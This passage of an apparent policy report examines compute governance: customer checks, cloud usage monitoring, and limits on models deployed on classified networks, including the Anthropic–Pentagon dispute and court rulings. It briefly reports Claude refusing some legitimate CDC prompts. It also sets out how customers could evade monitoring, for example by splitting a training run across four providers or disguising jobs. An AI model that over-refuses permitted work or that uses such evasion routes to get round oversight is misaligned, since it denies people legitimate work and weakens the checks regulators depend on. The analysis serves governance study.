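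The third method uses public records to compare the customer's stated use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that orders enormous amounts of compute would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method "low" because a moderately well-funded adversary could set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order. All three ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them against real evaders.

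### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

These checks can become expensive, as they have for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They respond that a high threshold would affect few customers, all of them rich, who already have the paperwork for their banks. That was a good reply in 2023, but it works less well for the November rule, because an operator has to check all of its larger customers to find out which ones have a Chinese parent. The government also faces costs. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would close the gap.

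Egan and Heim answer privacy concerns by arguing that providers could apply the threshold using only their billing records. This should satisfy most companies, but a foreign ministry may object to the customer file that the checks create. An American supplier would have a record of how much compute the ministry wanted, which officials were responsible and what they said it was for, and a US court could order the supplier to produce it. The ministry could protect itself by keeping the stated purpose vague, but the record would then be nearly useless.

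The objection that customers will go elsewhere is harder to answer. Egan and Heim accept that if the US acted alone, it could drive customers who value privacy to places with lighter rules. They hoped to prevent this by negotiating common standards, as governments did for banks through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. Compute has no equivalent of the task force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls that lead banks to scrutinize customers from those countries more closely.

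A state can leave American cloud providers by moving to a rival cloud or by buying its own hardware. It may even buy the hardware from the same companies, in which case it faces a check when it places the order and perhaps no other until it needs more chips.

### A shell company

Suppose a company founded in Singapore eight months ago orders 2,000 advanced chips. It has a local director, an office and a website about logistics software. Five other companies own 20% each, so no single owner reaches the 25% ownership threshold. Someone may still exercise substantial control, but the seller will learn this only if the company admits it or the filings reveal it.

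A careful seller would probably catch a crude shell company, because the order is far too large for the business, the source of the money is unclear, and the buyer may not be able to name a building with enough power. Egan and Heim add that few organisations want this much compute, so investigators could look at many of them individually. But a more patient restricted firm could buy a real data-centre company with customers and audited accounts, and the same seller would then see little that looked suspicious.

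Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to start in January 2024 would help by requiring companies to tell FinCEN who controlled them. The Trump administration has since eliminated most of that reporting, according to Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026). Banks must still collect ownership information from business customers, though in November FinCEN proposed changing how often, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Chip sellers therefore have less information to check a customer's claims against than Egan and Heim expected.

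These checks also assume that the seller is honest. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations that the group showed inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

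### A data centre with a restricted tenant

A know-your-customer check can correctly identify the buyer and still miss who later uses the chips. For example, a Malaysian data-centre company might order 5,000 chips, and the seller might confirm its owners, building and power supply. If the company rents 1,000 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer six months later, the seller's check will not have covered that subsidiary.

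Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. It is also suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, which would be a separate violation. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA. Deals of that size give a seller a strong financial reason not to check a customer too closely.

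Until November, export rules did not directly cover the rental, although selling the same chips to the subsidiary would have required a licence. The new rule closes much of this gap. If the chips are H100s, 1,000 of them total about 15.8 million units, which is above the threshold. The Malaysian company would therefore need a licence, even if it took on the tenant after the original sale. Renting out 700 would keep it below the threshold, at about 11 million units. To prevent operators from avoiding the threshold by spreading a tenant across several sites, BIS adds up capacity at data centres that are networked to work as one. Tenants who split their rentals among separate operators are harder to detect, and detecting them depends on monitoring usage.

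The rule still relies on the data-centre operator to find out who its tenant is, even though the tenant pays the operator. NVIDIA cannot see the tenants of a data centre it does not run. If the tenant resells the compute, the operator may not know the final user either. If the Chinese developer rents through a company that hides its ownership, the operator faces the same difficulty as the seller in the Singapore example. Washington can refuse to license more chips to an operator that breaks the rule, but this matters mostly to operators that plan to grow.

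### A government buying for itself

Suppose the digital ministry of a friendly country orders 10,000 chips for a national data centre. Its identity is beyond doubt, and the address is a government site. The ministry has no shareholders, so it has no hidden owners. It is on no restricted list and can pay. The seller can truthfully complete every step of the check and still not know what the chips will be used for.

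Comparing the stated use with the line of business does not help when the customer is a state. The check is meant to catch orders that do not fit the customer, but a state runs hospitals, collects taxes, teaches children, intercepts phone calls and fights wars, so almost any order fits. "Public services and research" would be an accurate answer on the form and cover nearly all of these activities. The ministry could also lend the machines to the country's intelligence service, and the seller would have no way to tell because the name on the contract would still be correct.

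Some organisations would fail the initial checks. A defence ministry would struggle to qualify as a validated end user because of the ban on military ties, and particular agencies may be on the Entity List. But these rules classify customers by type of organisation, and governments can relax them for allies, as the US did when it let the Emirati armed forces receive chips without a licence.

Egan and Heim's scheme includes monitoring a customer's consumption after the sale to detect a change of use. That requires a cloud provider between the customer and the chips. They left open the possibility of extending the scheme to organisations that run their own hardware, which would monitor themselves and keep records for the regulator. A large company might do this because its own government could fine it, but a ministry running an air-gapped site would be keeping records on itself for a foreign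 regulator that cannot inspect them without an invitation.

The seller and its government have the most influence over the ministry before the chips ship. They can refuse the sale, reduce the number of chips or make the sale conditional on inventory logs and regular reports, as BIS does for validated end users. Those reports would cover how many chips the ministry has and where they are. To learn what the chips are used for, the seller would have to negotiate some form of access, and many of these buyers bought their own hardware to avoid granting it.

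## Usage monitoring, by content and by metadata

To learn what a customer does after passing checks at the point of sale, a provider has to observe the service in use. In *content monitoring*, the provider reads a model's prompts and outputs or uses software to classify them. In *metadata monitoring*, it tracks quantities such as chip-hours, power draw and network traffic without reading the customer's data. Model developers rely mainly on content monitoring, while cloud providers rely mainly on metadata monitoring.

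### Reading the prompts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles suspected misuse of Claude. The first alert may come from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations or public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to work out what the user was trying to do and how, and identify who is behind it where the evidence allows. Anthropic bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to strengthen its defences.

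Someone who asks Claude how a certain router stores passwords could be a student or a network engineer. Fifty questions about one electricity company's routers would look very different, but only to a reviewer who could see them together.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because it had enough detail on them to analyse the attackers' techniques. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. A cloud provider renting chips to the same people could not have produced this study from its billing and power records.

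Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, hackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys left in the code (Paganini, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*, 2026). If the hackers had used an open-weight model on rented chips, the cloud provider would have seen only a long inference job.

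Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes another case, in which people trying to defeat identity checks used covert accounts, connected through US proxies to hide their location, and tried to engineer deadlier viruses. Because their apparent location was false, Anthropic presumably detected them from the content of their requests. On an air-gapped copy of the model, Anthropic would have had neither the location nor the requests.

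Anthropic also found spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and people building systems to identify and monitor dissidents. These cases show that reading prompts uncovers plans that no other record would reveal. They don't show what share of misuse the company catches, because it chose the most notable cases and nobody can count the operations it missed.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's arrangement for customers who refuse to let it keep their prompts, entered public beta in November 2026. The arrangement helps these customers detect misuse themselves, using records that stay in their own cloud. This gives a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password most of what it needs. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, outsiders will learn of it only if the warning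 also leaves the customer's cloud. The problem is worse on classified networks, where the agency that uses the model also controls the logs.

### What a cloud provider can infer

Heim and colleagues proposed metadata monitoring in 2024 so that cloud providers could help regulators without opening customers' data. The provider would look for the training profile described earlier, which combines many linked chips, steady use and little internet traffic. A model serving the public, by contrast, exchanges data with the internet all day.

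Heim and colleagues suggest a way for providers to turn these clues into a routine check. A provider would first list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would run known jobs on each one, record their power draw, network traffic and chip use, and use these records to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who rent such a configuration would declare what they intend to run, and the provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result and follow up on mismatches.

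The evidence that classifiers can separate training from inference is encouraging but thin. Researchers at MIT released measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy in a somewhat different task, telling apart jobs that used ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues note that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be messier.

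Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten of them are undeclared training runs. A classifier that errs 5% of the time in both directions would flag nine or ten of these runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be wrong. The provider could accept this if a flag led only to a phone call, but it would be a serious problem if each flag went straight to a regulator.

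Customers may also disguise their jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates classification as usable today where customers cooperate, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A data-centre operator that only leases out space has less information, mainly power readings. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

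### Counting the FLOP

The size of a job is easier to estimate than its type:

FLOP = chips × seconds × speed per chip × utilisation

The first three terms give the upper limit already mentioned. Multiplying that limit by utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that the job achieves, gives an estimate. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. The chips perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

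Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate. If the provider in this example assumed 30%, it would record 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that the customer had stayed under a threshold of 10²⁶. If it assumed 60%, it would record 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. A provider can narrow the range by reading the chips' operation counters or measuring how fast data moves to and from memory. Power draw also helps, though it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

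A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it is multiplying. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at 34% utilisation. With a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, the formula gives only about 38,000, so they presumably assumed a lower speed. A regulator would have to settle how to measure chip speed before it could compare totals from different providers.

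### One training run, four providers

A customer who wants to stay below a reporting threshold can divide the work among several cloud providers. The table shows what each provider would see if the customer in the example used four, either all at once or one after another.

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Days at each provider | FLOP per second | Total FLOP at 40% utilisation | Upper limit from the bill alone |
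|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10,000 | 290 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Four at the same time | 2,500 | 290 | 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Four in succession | 10,000 | 72 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a single provider would warn the customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold, on about days 145 and 231. With four providers, none would send a warning, since each would count only 25% of the threshold. A cautious provider that assumed the chips ran at full speed throughout would count 63%, still below the threshold.

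Using four providers in succession is technically easy. The customer copies the partly trained weights to the next provider and continues training, which takes three transfers in all. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider would then see that a customer with 10,000 chips was on pace to reach the threshold in 290 days, and could reasonably ask why the customer was leaving after 72.

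Running the job at four sites at once hides the rate better, because at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second a customer would need more than three years to reach the threshold. But the sites have to keep exchanging model updates over ordinary long-distance links, which slows training and produces outgoing traffic that providers already meter. Inference doesn't require this exchange because each query is independent, so a customer can spread queries over as many providers as it likes.

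A capacity threshold is harder to avoid in this way. The November export rule applies at roughly 760 chips of about this speed, so a customer with a Chinese parent company would have to divide the 10,000 chips among at least 14 operators to keep each below it.

### Auditing the cloud provider

Regulators could also check the cloud providers' own figures. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the compute each provider has supplied to each customer. The provider would gather its records of which chips it allocated to whom, along with bills and any measurements of utilisation or power. It would apply the formula to each job, add up the results by customer and compare the total with the chip-hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only heavy users in places where BIS sees a high risk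 of restricted uses.

They rate this method "medium", the same as their enhanced identity checks. They think it would probably need a platform on which cloud providers shared information, as banks do to detect fraud, because otherwise a customer could split its work among them, as in the example. Adding the four totals would give the customer's full 10²⁶ FLOP, but the platform would have to recognise the four accounts as one customer. If each account belonged to a different shell company, the audit would face all the difficulties of tracing ownership. A provider outside US jurisdiction might also have no reason to join.

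Reports could also come too late. If providers report twice a year and the job spends 72 days at each, it could reach its third provider before the first one reports anything.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend on documents from the companies under scrutiny, and that these documents could be false. They also note that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. An audit of only the heaviest users would miss them.

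On sovereign compute, the usefulness of billing records depends on whether the operator and the user are separate organisations. A French regulator could audit the customer bills of S3NS, the Thales subsidiary. When a ministry runs its own servers for its own staff, an auditor would have only the ministry's own account of its usage. Ansari names this as the main limit of billing records, which cover only each provider's own services and not on-premise hardware. Sensors outside the chips could provide independent measurements there, but only if the ministry let someone install them.

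### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how much a large cloud provider can find out without reading a customer's data. After press reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry, interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

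On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying the newspaper had made "additional and precise allegations".

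This second review led Microsoft to switch off some of the ministry's services without opening the ministry's content. The review covered Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff of the result on 25 September. He also credited *The Guardian*, whose sources included people outside Microsoft with information that the company's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining.

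Both reviews relied on Microsoft's internal documents, but the first found nothing and the second found enough to act on, probably because the second team knew what to look for. A large storage bill in the Netherlands could be for satellite images, tax records or backups, but it becomes evidence once someone alleges that a particular unit is keeping intercepted calls there. Metadata can help confirm an accusation, but in this case a journalist had to make it first.

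The customer, Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence, had time to prepare before Microsoft cut off its access. Within days of the article, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the country, according to a later report in *The Guardian*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in part. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying the unit had backed up its data before the cutoff. Microsoft enforced its own rules, but its decision may have done little to stop the surveillance.

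The May statement also excluded anything on customers' own servers and the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. If Unit 8200 had kept the recordings on its own machines, Microsoft might have had a licence invoice but would have had no record of how much the unit was storing.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Hackers have more alternatives than Unit 8200, which reportedly had another cloud to go to. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attackers who use AI agents. The agency has seen a "marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use software built for authorised security tests, which lets a model carry out an attack largely by itself. They run it with what the NCSC calls "cheap,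 capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex, one of these security-testing tools, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

Open models and resellers undermine monitoring in different ways. No model developer can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine. If he rents chips, the cloud provider sees a small inference job that is unlikely to reach any compute threshold. An illegal reseller sells access to a commercial model, often through stolen or falsely registered accounts. The developer still receives every prompt and can classify it, but the name on the account doesn't identify the user, and the prompts of many buyers may be mixed together. Banning the account hurts the reseller, but the buyers can move to another reseller.

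The evidence doesn't establish that monitoring has simply pushed attackers elsewhere. The NCSC's figures cover only attacks that took place, so they can't show how many people gave up after a ban, or whether today's attackers ever used a monitored service. The rise may be due more to the spread of the attack tools than to monitoring. Many attackers among the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study also kept using a monitored model when open ones were already available, presumably because it was better or more convenient. But that study ends in March 2026, and attackers' habits may have changed since.

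The usefulness of monitoring depends heavily on how much better the monitored models are than open ones. An evaluation described by Lawfare compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both released at most about two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting new vulnerabilities. This fits the NCSC's findings that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. If open models stay a few months behind, providers can monitor use of the newest abilities for about that long. That period had already ended for most of what attackers were doing in the autumn of 2026.

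The misuse that Anthropic reported in September seems especially easy to move to systems the company cannot monitor. It involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos-class models appeared only in one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). This may mean that the safeguards on the strongest models work, or that the people involved did not need those models. In the latter case, open models could soon do the same work unobserved.

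Displacement only somewhat weakens the case for monitoring ordinary criminals, because every ban still slows them down and every investigation still gives defenders something to use. It weakens the case for monitoring governments much more. A ministry that owns chips can download an open-weight model and run it without a developer or cloud provider, giving up only the difference in quality between that model and the best closed ones. If it wants to run one of those closed models in its own building, it has to get the weights from the developer, who can set conditions before handing them over.

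## Models licensed for on-premise and classified networks

A developer that hands over a closed model's weights still has five ways to influence how the model is used. It can train limits into the model, ship monitoring software with it, write conditions into the licence, control the supply of new versions and place its own staff with the customer. Most of these restrain the customer to some degree but give the developer almost no information about how the model is used.

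A model's trained behaviour is stored in its weights. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, a copy on a ministry's own servers will refuse them too, with or without a network connection, but the developer will not learn of the refusal. A host with access to the weights may also be able to train the model further, which can weaken its refusals, although the licence would normally forbid this.

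Safeguards shipped with a model are separate programs that run beside it, such as a classifier that scores each prompt for signs of misuse. They work offline, but the records they produce belong to whoever holds the machines.

Licence terms record what the customer has promised, but the developer will learn of a breach only if someone discloses it, such as an employee, a contractor or a journalist.

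A model on an isolated network doesn't improve by itself, so the customer must eventually return to the developer for a newer one. The developer can then refuse, renegotiate or deliver a model that behaves differently. The developer also learns a little from customers' complaints about what didn't work.

Of the five, only on-site staff can observe the model in use, and they see only what the host lets them see. On a classified network, they may not be able to tell their own managers what they saw.

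### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

The best public evidence of what a developer can see on a classified network comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) has used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers and delivered through Anthropic's partner companies. The Department and Anthropic came into dispute in early 2026 over limits on use, and the company had to explain in court what it could see and do. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts on 27 August.

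The commercial version of Claude has live safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. It therefore has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit".

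Presumably either the Department or the contractor that runs the cloud can read the scores. The scores could help an inspector general catch an analyst who was looking up his ex-wife, but they don't help a developer find out whether the Department as a whole is keeping its commitments.

Anthropic also says that once a model is on the Department's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. A deployed Claude model is static. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the Department test the replacement on prompts that resemble real work before anyone uses it. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

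Most of this rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. Anthropic had an obvious motive to deny the accusation that it kept a back door. But the government had possession of the systems, was auditing them for intrusions, and offered nothing to rebut him. It also backed away from its original claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Outsiders are unlikely to get better evidence about a classified network.

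Customers of Anthropic's ordinary service are much more exposed to losing access to a model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the complaints that followed when the company suspended a model in June 2026, which it could not have done with Claude Gov.

Anthropic did find out about one military use of its technology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that the company raised concerns with the defence software firm Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Judge Lin found that the government's record did not show whether the Anthropic executive who asked about the operation was worried about reliability, law or morality. Anthropic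 did nothing to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection. Since Anthropic cannot see prompts, whatever the executive knew must have come from people or the press.

### A fight over a clause nobody could enforce

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act.

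Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March the Department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

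The disputed clause probably had some effect even though Anthropic had no means of policing it. Government lawyers read contracts and tell officials what they may not do, and a breach that leaked would have given Anthropic grounds to end the supply. An unenforceable promise restrains a bureaucracy more than it would restrain a criminal, but the developer can't tell whether the promise was kept or a breach was well hidden.

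The Pentagon may also have wanted more than a change of wording. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models that would carry out domestic surveillance and run autonomous weapons. If so, the limits that mattered were in the weights. Judge Lin's finding that the policy is purely contractual suggests instead that Claude Gov might well do such work if asked. Neither side has published a test that would settle this.

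The only refusal that Judge Lin described in any detail happened in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The case shows how trained limits work after delivery. Anthropic learned of the refusals because the agency's work had stalled.

### OpenAI's agreement and the word "verify"

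On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal to put models on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" that prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company argued that its limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's because of how it would deliver the model.

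| Means of influence | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Anthropic's training, adapted for national security work | No models without safety training |
| Shipped safeguards | A monitor that scores prompts but cannot block them; Anthropic cannot see the scores | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Licence terms | Two outright prohibitions | "All lawful purposes", with limits that mostly refer to existing law |
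| Control of new versions | Anthropic trains them; the Department tests them and decides when to use them | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems |
| Staff | Cleared employees helped to adapt a model | Cleared engineers with the customer, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |

Anthropic also had cleared staff, who according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* fine-tuned a version of Claude Sonnet for the classified environment. The main difference is that OpenAI's model stays in a cloud where the company operates the safety software. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", but that depends on several other conditions.

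The prompts must pass through software that OpenAI itself operates. This is plausible because the deal is cloud-only and excludes *edge devices* (computers built into equipment such as drones). But a classified cloud normally sits inside an isolated network that a cleared contractor runs for the government, so OpenAI could not monitor it from San Francisco. Either OpenAI's cleared staff would have to run the classifiers from inside the network, or someone else would have to install the updates the company sent.

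The classifiers must also be able to recognise a violation, which the contract makes very hard. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match phone-location records bought from a data broker against home addresses in Ohio. A classifier could easily notice that the people are probably Americans. However, the agreement bans surveillance that is "intentional" and monitoring that is "unconstrained", and it lets the Department handle private information for a defined foreign intelligence purpose. Whether this query breaks the agreement depends on an authorisation that does not appear in the prompt, so OpenAI's reviewer would have to ask the agency under review about it.

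For weapons, OpenAI relies less on monitoring than on the engineering argument that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. This is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weaker one for a weapon that stays connected, which could in principle send a picture to the cloud and receive a decision back. A cloud model could also choose the targets while separate software fires the weapon. OpenAI's classifiers might detect the targeting request, but not whether a person approved the strike.

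OpenAI's statement does not specify who receives alerts, whether alerts can leave the classified network, or whether reviewers may open the prompts behind them. Safety researchers "in the loop" might read flagged conversations every day, or they might mostly give technical advice. Even with a security clearance, they could see only the information the agency accepted they needed for their work, so the agency would decide how much they could check. A researcher who found a breach could go to an inspector general or a cleared congressional committee, but could not describe it to an uncleared board member or the public.

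OpenAI can hardly monitor "independently" when the government grants the clearances, classifies the records and authorises the network. If the system works as OpenAI describes, the company will see far more than Anthropic did and would probably notice a crude or careless breach. But it would be monitoring with the permission of its customer, the Department, which could narrow that permission without telling anyone outside.

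The contract's limits are also looser than the red lines they are supposed to protect. The ban on letting OpenAI's model direct autonomous weapons by itself applies only where the law or Pentagon rules require human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies as they stand today. In the contract language it has published, the weapons directive is dated 25 January 2023, but the reference to "applicable" Pentagon directives on intelligence has no date.

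On 2 March, OpenAI added language to its statement that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This is probably the easiest of OpenAI's listed limits to check, because it depends on who the customer is, which a company usually knows. OpenAI has not updated the statement since, and it includes no count of alerts or blocked requests and no outside audit. OpenAI's claim about verification described a design the day after the deal, and the statement gives the public no results to test it against.

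### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Judge Lin ruled in San Francisco on the older statute, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts and that a company arguing openly about contract terms was not an adversary. She noted that many defence technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its questions and public criticism. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She set the designation aside but accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

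Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person", not only an "adversary", may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or deny its use.

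Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary meaning, which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On this reading a supplier needs no bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, that these restrictions had already stopped it from doing work for government users, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority also found no violation of free speech because, in its view, the Department acted on the company's refusal of a contract term and not on its advocacy. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which relies on the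 timeline. The Department had given Anthropic a share of a $200 million contract in July 2025, when the company was already a vocal advocate of AI safety, and turned hostile only when the talks collapsed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should be read in light of the terms listed with it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covered only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same label. She did not decide the free speech question.

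The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of hers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

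### Influence through the next version

The Washington ruling bears on what a provider can do after delivery mainly through its answer to Anthropic's point about the kill switch. Without needing to find that Anthropic had a remote control, the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.

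The judges had explored this idea at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested setting aside "the kill switch in real time" because the government still faced an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Suppose an agency runs version 1 of a model and the developer trains a version 2 that refuses a kind of targeting work. The agency tests version 2, discovers the refusals and stays with version 1, which works exactly as it did before. But version 1 falls further behind every month while the agency's rivals upgrade. The developer's leverage depends on how much more valuable the new model is than the old one, and in a field that moves this fast that gap can become large within a year.

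The leverage is also limited because an agency that dislikes version 2 can buy from another developer or download an open-weight model. It would lose only version 2's advantage over the best alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Testing also offers some protection against surprises, and Judge Lin noted that the Department does not dispute that it controls when a new Claude goes into service. Tests on sample prompts could still miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, which is the kind that would worry a commander most.

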